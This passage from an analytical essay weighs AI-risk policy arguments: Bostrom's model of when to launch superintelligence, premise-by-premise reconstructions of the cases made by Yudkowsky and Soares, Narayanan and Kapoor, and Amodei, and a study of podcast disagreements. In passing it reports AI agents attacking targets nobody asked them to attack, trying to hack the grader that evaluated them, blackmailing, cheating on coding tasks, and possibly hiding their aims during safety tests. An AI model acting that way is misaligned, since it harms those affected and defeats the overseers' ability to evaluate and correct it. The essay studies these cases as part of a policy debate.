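| The same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| Half the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter of the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The chance of extinction is 1 percent a year in every row, but the acceptable total risk varies from 2 to 33 percent. People who disagree this much about whether AI is worth the danger may disagree only about how much good it does people to keep getting richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes Jones's explanation that, beyond a certain point on this scale, "life becomes increasingly valuable" as consumption grows.

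Jones also considers AI that lowers death rates. Bostrom notes that this greatly increases the extinction risk that is acceptable in Jones's model. Someone who is already comfortable may gain little from another doubling of income but a great deal from another 40 years of life. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI would mainly bring wealth or longer life, which is a question about medicine and economics rather than values.

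### The old, the young and the worse off

Using an average of 40 remaining years leaves out the conflict between people who have 8 years left and people who have 60. If a successful launch would give everyone another 20 years, a person with 8 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 71 percent, while a person with 60 left would gain only if the risk were below 25 percent.

If a successful launch would give people a lifespan of 1,400 years, someone with 8 years left and a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country would both rather launch today than never, but they would disagree about waiting. Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's formula, the person with 8 years left, whose yearly chance of dying is 12.5 percent, should want to launch once the risk is down to 54 percent. The 20-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a launch,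 so waiting a year barely reduces her expected lifespan. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should want to wait until the launch is very safe or she is a good deal older.

The average also exaggerates the loss of life from a short delay. At a death rate of 2.5 percent, about 200 million people would die in the first year. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the population, because most people alive today are young enough to live for decades more. If the formula uses the actual death rate and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk is down to about 6 percent instead of 19. If the risk started at 20 percent, people should wait for several years rather than eight months, even if the formula includes the rise in their death rate as they age.

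Bostrom says that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore favor an earlier launch. He adds that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

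Giving extra weight to the worse off can move the date either way, depending on who counts as worse off. The date moves earlier if the worse off are the people with the fewest years left, who are mostly old, and later if they are the people who have lived the shortest time. Bostrom rejects the second measure. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because she has had fewer years so far.

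Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70. On this view, dying at 30 is a misfortune, but living to 500 is not much better than living to 70. The best launch date would then be significantly later. Bostrom thinks the view is tempting mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but much weaker evidence about whether the seventh century of a life is worth as much as the first, which matters because a 1,400-year life would consist mostly of such later centuries.

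### Doubts about the medicine

A superintelligence might leave us alive and still fail to stop ageing, or its owners might keep the treatment for themselves. Such doubts have to be very strong to change the simple result. Suppose a launch that didn't kill everyone had only a 10 percent chance of producing the 1,400-year lifespan, and otherwise left people with their usual 40 years. The average would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance of the longer lifespan, the limit would be 25 percent. The limits stay this high partly because the model counts a small chance of an enormous lifespan as a large benefit, which people who dislike gambling may reject.

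Unequal access has a similarly small effect on the average. If half of humanity got the treatment and the rest gained nothing, the limit on acceptable risk would be 94 percent. But people who knew they would not get it would be risking their lives only to extend other people's by centuries, and by the model's standard they should accept no risk.

The assumption that failure means a quick death has a larger effect. Someone might use a superintelligence to enslave everyone else, or the superintelligence might keep people alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good, the limit would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

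Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom models this by assuming the death rate drops to 1/1,400 when AGI becomes available but before anyone deploys it. In one scenario with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and with a discount rate of 1.5 percent it is almost 15 years. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI.

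But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main tables leave it out. In later replies to critics, he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, people could get some of the medical benefit they hope for from a launch without launching.

### Wanting children and humanity to survive

Most people see a difference between extinction and eight billion separate deaths, but the claim that everyone dies either way treats them as equivalent. *The Paradox of Doom* points out that people who care about more than themselves can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. A mother may be far less frightened by a 10 percent chance that she dies and her children survive than by a 10 percent chance that they all die.

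Bostrom thinks the effects of people's love for their relatives may roughly cancel out. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might accept an earlier one for their grandparents'. This seems plausible for families who are all alive now, but the argument leaves out a woman of 30 who hopes to have grandchildren one day, and anyone who wants there to be people in 500 years.

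One critic illustrated the omission by comparing two gambles. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people are chosen at random to die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Each person has the same prospects in both, so the simple model rates the gambles equally. Yet most people would consider the second monstrous, and anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the first is even worse, because the second leaves 240 million people who could carry on.

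Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. He also said the lottery would produce a terrible inequality between the living and the dead. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on values that his model doesn't contain, so they are also reasons not to base policy on the model alone.

Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can justify a much longer wait before launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year. By Bostrom's formula, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32 percent, and can expect to live for 774 years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for humanity's sake, they could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16 percent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI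 deployment risk* (2021) likewise finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people should accept more.

Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far less on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste than on their present citizens. That shows that people give the future less weight than the present, but not that they give it none. The calculation above suggests that even a little concern for the future can double the wait.

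### Whose decision it is

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of recklessness and notes that Bostrom's paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk. In the paper's main tables, this happens only when safety research achieves nothing and the discount rate is zero. With a 3 percent discount rate, the recommendation in the same case changes to "never".

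His other objections apply to the more cautious results as well. The model counts longer and better lives as a benefit but doesn't account for whether people would accept the risk to get them. Häggström thinks ordinary people wouldn't accept a 95 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, or a 20 percent risk, or even 1 percent. He offers no survey, and people's first reactions to strange questions may not last. But if he is right, a planner who launched anyway would be overriding people's preferences for their own good, and he rejects that kind of paternalism when the launch might kill everyone.

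Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't discuss consent. The omission matters because the comparison with surgery is appealing partly because patients normally choose their operations. Building a superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once, including healthy 20-year-olds who would prefer to wait for a safer one. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a total ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

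Bostrom can fairly answer that he was working out what would benefit existing people, not who should decide. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving research into military programmes or becoming permanent. The duty to ask for people's consent is also hard to apply, because a pause would lead to the deaths of some people whom an earlier launch would have saved, and they may not have agreed to the pause. If neither group has consented, Häggström's rule favours waiting only if exposing people to a new danger is worse than leaving them to die of an old one.

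## Three published arguments taken apart, premise by premise

Bostrom wrote his assumptions as symbols, so Häggström could say exactly what he thought was missing. Books and essays for the general public rarely state their premises so clearly. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor want something much closer to ordinary regulation, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down without stopping. Readers who want to know why they disagree have to find the premises themselves.

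Listing the forecast first and the policy last shows which premises the author needed to get from "this will happen" to "do this". When an author has left out a premise, the fair way to fill the gap is with the weakest one that completes the argument, even if the author also believes something stronger.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: a ban

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is a review by someone who agrees with about half of the book. It identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length, and two that they rely on but barely argue (lines 3 and 7 here). With the other steps added, their case looks like this:

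1. A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to. (Descriptive, stated.)
2. It would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect. (Descriptive, stated.)
3. Nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. (Descriptive, hidden.)
4. No existing plan would save us. (Descriptive, stated.)
5. Theory, analogies and the misbehaviour of weaker systems can justify near-certainty about a system nobody has built. (Epistemic standard, hidden.)
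6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. (Forecast.)
7. There is nothing to gain by waiting for clearer warnings. (Mixed, hidden.)
8. A worldwide ban, enforced like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, would stop anyone from building one. (Descriptive, stated.)
9. Preventing everyone's death is worth giving up the benefits of superintelligence while the ban lasts. (Value, partly stated.)
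10. It is also worth some risk of war with a country that defies the ban. (Value, stated by Yudkowsky in Time.)
11. So governments should ban superintelligence and enforce the ban by force if necessary. (Policy.)

The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about line 3. Sceptics imagine "a much better version of ChatGPT" that helps to cure cancer without wanting anything for itself. If developers can build that and stop there, they can avoid killing anyone. Few sceptics expect to build a hostile superintelligence and then outwit it.

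Amodei similarly complains that pessimists have a hidden assumption that AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter in *on the adolescence of technology*, an online discussion of his essay, replies that the supposed assumption is "a carefully argued conclusion". Both could be right, since a writer can argue for a premise in one place and take it for granted in another. Anyone who calls a premise hidden should therefore say which text it is missing from.

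Line 7 combines a forecast that clear warnings will come too late with a judgment that acting early sacrifices little by comparison. The Argument reports Yudkowsky's view that if you think a plane has a 50 percent chance of crashing, you ground it first and let the engineers investigate afterwards. That is obviously right for a plane, because the passengers can take another one, but people who hope that AI will cure them may have no alternative. The reviewer also doubts the forecast, because researchers have already caught AIs attempting complicated deceptions and learned a good deal from them.

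Yudkowsky's forecast explains much of the premise about war, as it did his remark about how many people must survive, even though this premise seems to depend the most on unusual values. Suppose that bombing a data centre might start a nuclear war that kills five billion of the eight billion people now alive. Someone who counts only deaths among those eight billion should favour the strike if the chance of war is less than 1.6 times (8 divided by 5) the amount by which the strike reduces the chance of extinction. She should accept up to an 80 percent chance of war to cut the chance of extinction from 99.5 percent to 49.5 percent, but no more than an 8 percent chance to cut it from 10 percent to 5 percent.

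The calculation leaves out some things that matter. Many people think starting a war is worse than failing to prevent the same number of deaths, and people in countries with no part in the dispute would die without having had a say. But governments do run risks of this kind, and Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that policymakers have made such calculations since 1945. The war in Ukraine may have made a Russian nuclear strike more likely, but Brennan doesn't think that means NATO should have left Ukraine without help.

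### The complaint that nobody can test the forecast

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, spend much of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizing the epistemic standard in line 5. They agree that demanding an actual hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they want a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, so that observations could count against it.

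The founders don't think Yudkowsky and Soares have one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is very weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The founders answer that you could say the same about a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

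The book does treat bad behaviour as evidence. Its online supplement lists six kinds as signs of "alien" drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot calling itself MechaHitler. The founders reply that all of this is distinctly human. If friendly behaviour proves nothing and every kind of bad behaviour supports the theory, then no behaviour can count against it, and the founders call this method closer to theology than to science.

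This is a dispute over epistemic standards, since neither side has to say anything about whose lives count. One reply is that part of the complaint is inconsistent. The founders say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but they also say it would "most naturally predict" that we catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. If so, the theory does make a testable prediction, and it has done badly so far. Their stronger objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever new evidence arrives. That is a complaint about two people's record, and we can check it by looking up what they predicted and when.

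The colleague with the cookies is also not much like an AI. We know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, but nobody has any experience of superintelligence. An AI might also hide its aims, as Navaie warned that a model could during safety tests, so good behaviour alone doesn't show that it is friendly. The founders could answer that the chatbots of 2025 couldn't keep up such a pretence across millions of conversations. I think that is right about weak systems, but it becomes less reassuring as systems improve.

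The founders' own forecast also goes beyond the evidence. They expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive the first mistake. The founders reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages when it will be like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and that developers will notice and correct problems during those stages. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about systems nobody has built, and the founders support it with analogies to a software company and to genetically engineered humans.

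Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a dangerous AI would show that it was dangerous while people could still stop it, which is a descriptive question. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes a relevant incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating them. Yudkowsky and Soares could count this as another alien drive. The Mechanize founders could say that they had named reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) as a plausible risk, and that nobody was hurt. The incident would have been a better test if both sides had published their expectations beforehand.

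The complaint weakens the claim of near-certainty most, because a theory with few successful predictions can't support a probability of 99.5 percent. But this doesn't show that the probability is near zero, and many people would want a ban even if it were 10 percent.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and their later guide support this reconstruction:

1. AI changes society only as people put it to use, and organisations, laws and habits make this slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. (Descriptive, stated.)
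2. Better AI methods will not remove these bottlenecks. (Descriptive, stated.)
3. People equipped with AI tools can keep control of AI systems by means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. (Descriptive, stated.)
4. The history of technologies such as electricity is a better guide to AI than theories about superintelligence. (Epistemic standard, partly stated.)
5. So AI will transform society over decades, with people in charge of it. (Forecast.)
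6. Limiting powerful AI to a few approved organisations would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would create single points of failure. (Descriptive, stated.)
7. Measures that help society withstand and recover from harm would be useful even if the forecast is wrong. (Descriptive, stated.)
8. Governments should not impose drastic restrictions because of speculative dangers. (Mixed, stated.)
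9. Concentrated power and lost liberty are serious harms. (Value, partly stated.)
10. The remaining chance of catastrophe is worth accepting. (Value, hidden.)
11. So governments should build up society's resilience and avoid drastic restrictions. (Policy.)

The forecast in this argument depends partly on the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI partly by choosing to regulate it sensibly, which is one reason they call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. That makes the forecast harder to test. If governments ignored this advice and AI then caused a disaster, Narayanan and Kapoor could say nobody had treated AI as a normal technology. According to the guide, "normal" also doesn't mean mundane or predictable, so even large surprises needn't count against their view. Anyone who agrees with Mechanize's complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares should accept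 a version of it here. The claims about how slowly people adopt AI are much easier to check than the claim about control.

The word "speculative" in line 8 combines an epistemic standard, that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is too weak to rely on, with a political value, that people should be free to build things unless the government has strong evidence of danger. You can accept the first and reject the second. In aviation, a manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe before regulators let it fly. Someone who wants the same rule for AI may agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the evidence of catastrophe is weak, but think developers should have to provide evidence of safety.

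They have argued that estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. That is a fair criticism of the estimates, but line 10 is still needed. A government that lets development continue accepts the danger, whether or not anyone can estimate its size.

Resilience is also riskier than line 7 suggests. Better cyberdefences and incident reporting would help against criminals and careless companies, but would help very little if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence. A ban, in turn, would do great harm if AI turned out to be like electricity. People who are unsure which forecast is right have to decide which mistake would be worse, and that requires a view about what liberty is worth.

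### Amodei: a slower pace

Amodei rejects both a halt and business as usual. His argument, with some premises taken from his follow-up essay, is roughly this:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. (Descriptive, stated.)
2. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. (Descriptive, stated.)
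3. In 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the internet with a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers), and the possible damage would grow from there. (Descriptive, stated.)
4. So without a slowdown, AI could outrun our ability to understand and control it. (Forecast.)
5. If developers had an extra year or two and used it for safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk. (Descriptive, stated.)
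6. Companies in democracies can slow down without losing the lead to authoritarian states. (Descriptive, stated.)
7. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. (Value, stated.)
8. The added safety is worth a year or two's delay in AI's benefits. (Value, implied when he calls building too fast "reckless".)
9. With enough care, it is possible to build AI safely. (Descriptive, stated in the follow-up.)
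10. So companies and governments should slow AI down without stopping it. (Policy.)

Amodei puts the botnet's potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That alone would hardly justify the delay. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a slowdown that reduced this by half a percent would cost over $500 billion a year. The case for slowing down depends on the claim at the end of line 3 that much worse harms would follow as AI became more powerful.

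If those harms include human extinction, the delay is easier to justify. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a third of these deaths, and slowing down postpones this by two years, the delay leads to about 41 million deaths, or half a percent of the world's population. For someone who counts only deaths among people now alive, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that a head of safety at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent. At that level, a delay that removed only a tenth of the danger would save about twice as many lives, in expectation, as it lost. If the chance were half a percent, even a delay that removed all of the danger would barely be justified. Bostrom's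 1,400-year lifespans would make the loss from delay larger.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports the premise about keeping the lead. It argues that restrictions on American companies would probably shrink the American lead without ending it. The article puts China about six or seven months behind, so if American companies lost a year or two and China kept going at full speed, China would overtake them. But the article argues that China keeps up partly by "drafting", which means learning from American models and copying techniques that Americans have already shown to work. Without this help, it estimates, China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. These are estimates about a slowdown nobody has tried, but better evidence could settle much of this disagreement without anyone changing their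 values.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. It applies a game-theoretic model of two rivals in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which capped nuclear missiles, but such a limit would be harder to verify. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where an AI is answering ordinary questions.

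Amodei's company has promised less than he asks of the industry. Anthropic has committed unilaterally to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but Infobae points out that this lets others check Anthropic's conduct and does not slow the company down. His position may still be consistent, because less careful companies might take Anthropic's place if it slowed down alone. But that is another descriptive premise, and someone who doubts it can fairly ask why Anthropic doesn't slow down first.

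Line 9 is where Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this premise more than he argues for it. If Amodei came to share the book's forecast, he would by his own account have to stop building AI, even if his values stayed the same.

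### Torres's charge of concealed values

In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that what Yudkowsky and Soares leave out of their book is more interesting than what they include. According to Torres, they write as though nobody should ever build superintelligence, but want it as soon as someone can make it controllable, because they expect it to bring immortality, space colonies and digital minds that will replace us. This is a *transhumanist* ideal, one in which technology takes people far beyond their present abilities. Torres adds that the pair, like Ord, count our posthuman descendants as "humanity".

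The review has good evidence for part of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, said in a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Yudkowsky has also said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get "godlike" beings who care about each other and have fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off", though he insisted that we don't face that choice.

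But Torres also claims that the two don't care whether our species goes extinct, and the quotations don't establish that. In one of them, Yudkowsky says he sees the case for letting people alive today choose eternal youth without brain upgrades, which sounds like concern for ordinary humans. "Concealed" is also too strong for an ideal that he discusses in public and explained to Samuel in an interview. It would be fairer to say that the book omits it, and that readers who would hate the ideal might like to know about it.

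Brennan's essay criticises Torres's earlier writing, which groups transhumanism, longtermism and several other beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, when many people worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. The objection does little to defend Yudkowsky, since Torres can quote him directly, but it does defend readers who accept his forecast and reject transhumanism.

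Brennan makes another point that is more damaging to the charge. The investor Marc Andreessen shares many of Yudkowsky's assumptions about the future, including that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Yet Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are to blame for deaths, because AI could save the sick and the starving. If someone with this ideal can support either a ban or full-speed development, the ideal alone doesn't explain why Yudkowsky wants a ban.

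Even if Torres were right about everything that motivates Yudkowsky and Soares, their argument could still be sound. A dentist makes money from fillings, but that doesn't change whether the X-ray shows a cavity. His interests matter when you can't read the X-ray yourself and have to trust him, and then it makes sense to get a second opinion.

Amodei's essay contains claims of both kinds. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about two trillion dollars, and that some readers took the essay for a marketing ploy. Alberto takes Amodei at his word, because readers can look for flaws in the argument without rejecting its message. That works for the argument about China, which outsiders can check, but less well for Amodei's claims about Anthropic's internal progress. The outside evaluators he proposes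 could give a second opinion on those claims.

Yudkowsky's motives would matter if someone accepted his 99.5 percent estimate on trust alone. But he has long wanted people to build superintelligence, which should have tempted him to think it safe. His record is a better reason for doubt. The Truthdig review notes that he once predicted nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010.

### Replacing the suspected value

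We can test whether an argument depends on a value its author is suspected of holding by replacing that value with one the audience holds, keeping the descriptive premises the same, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, readers can accept the argument without sharing the suspected value, though that value may explain why the author cares about the subject. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument depends on the suspected value, and the author should have stated that value.

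On Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, the case for a ban now is just as strong if we replace the hope for a transhumanist future with a parent's wish that her children not be killed. Torres, for example, rejects nearly everything Yudkowsky hopes for, but agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone and also supports a ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to end the ban once someone can build superintelligence safely, while Torres wants it to be permanent. Some of this disagreement is descriptive, because Yudkowsky and Soares think controlling a superintelligence is possible in principle and Torres doesn't. But Torres also says that a controllable superintelligence would lead to posthumans replacing us, so proof that control was possible wouldn't settle the disagreement. Here the ideal does affect the policy, so someone who signs a petition for a ban has good reason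 to ask when it would end.

Torres's own position needs the same scrutiny. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce a moratorium, perhaps even a permanent one, without the threat of military force, and accuses Torres of not being honest about the downsides. An argument for a moratorium based on love of this planet instead of transhumanism still needs the premise about war. A permanent ban might require accepting more risk, because it would have to be enforced for longer.

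Narayanan and Kapoor may value liberty and distrust concentrated power, but their argument against restrictions can work without those values. A reader who cares only about surviving should still prefer resilience if she accepts all their descriptive premises, because restrictions would leak and create single points of failure. But if she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people will lose control of AI, she may want to try restrictions as well, even leaky ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to argue that liberty is worth some extra danger, and say how much.

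The value to replace in Amodei's argument is the one about authoritarian states. A reader in Jakarta may distrust Washington as much as Beijing and want neither to win. She can still accept outside evaluators and a slower pace, because a botnet that took over the internet would hurt her too. But she has no reason to accept the rest of the plan, which includes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese state media rejected the plan for much the same reason. Alberto quotes the Global Times as calling it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

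The premise about delay is harder to replace, because the sick and the old have more to lose by waiting, as they did in Bostrom's model. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* count lost cancer cures among the harms of an eighteen-month pause. Amodei takes this harm seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But someone whose cancer will kill her next year can accept all his descriptive premises and still be worse off under his plan. To accept the plan, she must put other people's safety ahead of her own last chance of survival.

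## What studies of the disagreement have found

Yudkowsky and Soares, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Amodei all need value premises to reach their policies, but Samuel's complaint about smuggled values matters most if values are also what divides them. Several groups of researchers have found that, on the whole, people argue much more about what AI will do than about what is worth wanting. But these researchers mostly studied disagreements about how dangerous AI is, and much less often those about what to do.

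### Sorting the arguments of podcast guests

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, except for two they couldn't obtain. The podcast consists of long interviews with scientists, executives and writers, many of whom talk about AI. The researchers collected 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from these interviews.

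Language models did the sorting. Two of them separately summarised what each guest had said about AI and broke it into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into five types:

- *factual*, such as "formal verification never reaches 100 percent certainty";
- *forecast*, such as "superintelligence will emerge gradually";
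- *causal*, such as "good AI systems can stop rogue ones";
- *definitional*, such as "true connection means being deeply understood";
- *evaluative*, such as "human company is better than a machine's".

Factual, forecast and causal premises are descriptive, and evaluative premises are value premises. A definition can contain an unstated value judgment, as the definitions of "existential risk" did.

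For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82 percent of the pairs. The next step was to look for the premises on which each of these incompatible pairs conflicted.

Some disagreements only follow from others, so the researchers also counted *root disagreements*, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. To find them, they used the models to estimate which disagreements would disappear if the speakers settled a given one. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on seven points. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for developers to add safeguards as they go, while Yampolskiy expects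 it to keep modifying itself beyond anyone's control. By the models' estimate, settling this would also settle four of the other points. The other two root disagreements are whether good AIs could stop rogue ones in time, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies is relevant to a danger that allows no second chance.

Guests talk about facts far more than values, so a simple count would show fewer disagreements over values even if values were just as divisive. To account for this, the researchers compared each type of premise's share of the disagreements with its share of all the premises in the two arguments. If two arguments have ten premises between them and two are evaluative, the expected share for values is 20 percent. The table gives the average shares of root disagreements, with the expected shares in brackets, for existential risk and two other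 debates.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |

Values account for about one in nine root disagreements about existential risk, fewer than expected, while causal claims and forecasts account for two-thirds. Pessimists don't rely on values more than optimists do. Once the researchers adjusted for topic, the two sides used about the same mix of premises.

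The debate about AI companions suggests that the method can find a conflict of values when there is one. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, says 80 percent of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that figure. He thinks human company is preferable anyway, so better measurements of loneliness wouldn't address his objection. Values make up 29.6 percent of the roots in this debate, nearly three times their share on existential risk. But the researchers had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare, and the excess over the expected 25.6 percent could easily be due to chance.

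Some disagreements are about facts and values in roughly equal measure. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help, which are causal questions. They also disagree about whether the change is desirable, and whether a change that is good on average but hurts many people calls for urgent action. Evidence about wages and employment could settle the causal questions, but they might still disagree about what society owes the people who are worse off.

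### Values that guests leave unstated

The podcast guests left 42.5 percent of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with 9 percent of their factual ones, so a study of what people say could miss disagreements about values. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models filled in whatever missing premises an argument needed to make sense, so unstated values could still show up as disagreements.

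This answers only part of the objection. Many arguments about extinction need the premise that extinction is bad, and if the models add it to both sides, they will correctly find no conflict. But suppose one guest would accept a 5 percent chance of extinction in return for a cure for cancer and another would not. If they are arguing only about whether AI could escape human control, neither argument needs the models to add a premise about that trade.

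Two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted arguments from 30 summaries. They extracted the arguments themselves and then read the models' versions. Both accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. That is a good result, but the models had also written the summaries. The students didn't check the later steps, in which the models decided which premises conflicted, what type each conflict was, and which conflicts were roots.

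The last of those decisions changes the result for values. If we count every disagreement about existential risk instead of only the roots, values make up 16.0 percent against an expected 16.6, and the difference could be chance. The conclusions about facts, forecasts and causes hold whichever way we count, but the shortfall in values appears only when we leave out the disagreements that the models classified as derivative. The researchers nonetheless say that their conclusions hold either way.

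They may well be right to set them aside. Someone who thinks AI could never kill anyone will naturally think worrying about it is a waste of effort, and he might stop thinking so if he changed his mind about the danger. But he might also have other reasons, and a model's prediction of what he would say is a guess.

The five types also lack a proper category for disagreements about epistemic standards. In one comparison, Marc Andreessen complains that nobody can test claims about existential risk, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way in which an AI might escape. The models classified this as a factual disagreement. In another comparison of the two, the researchers themselves classified a dispute about whether the risk argument is falsifiable as evaluative. They resolved too few labels by hand to affect the percentages, and they acknowledge the gap in their scheme. Still, some of the 11.1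 percent may be disagreement about evidence rather than ethics, and some disputes about evidence may have been classified as factual.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, and the journal Risk Analysis published an article about it in 2025. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

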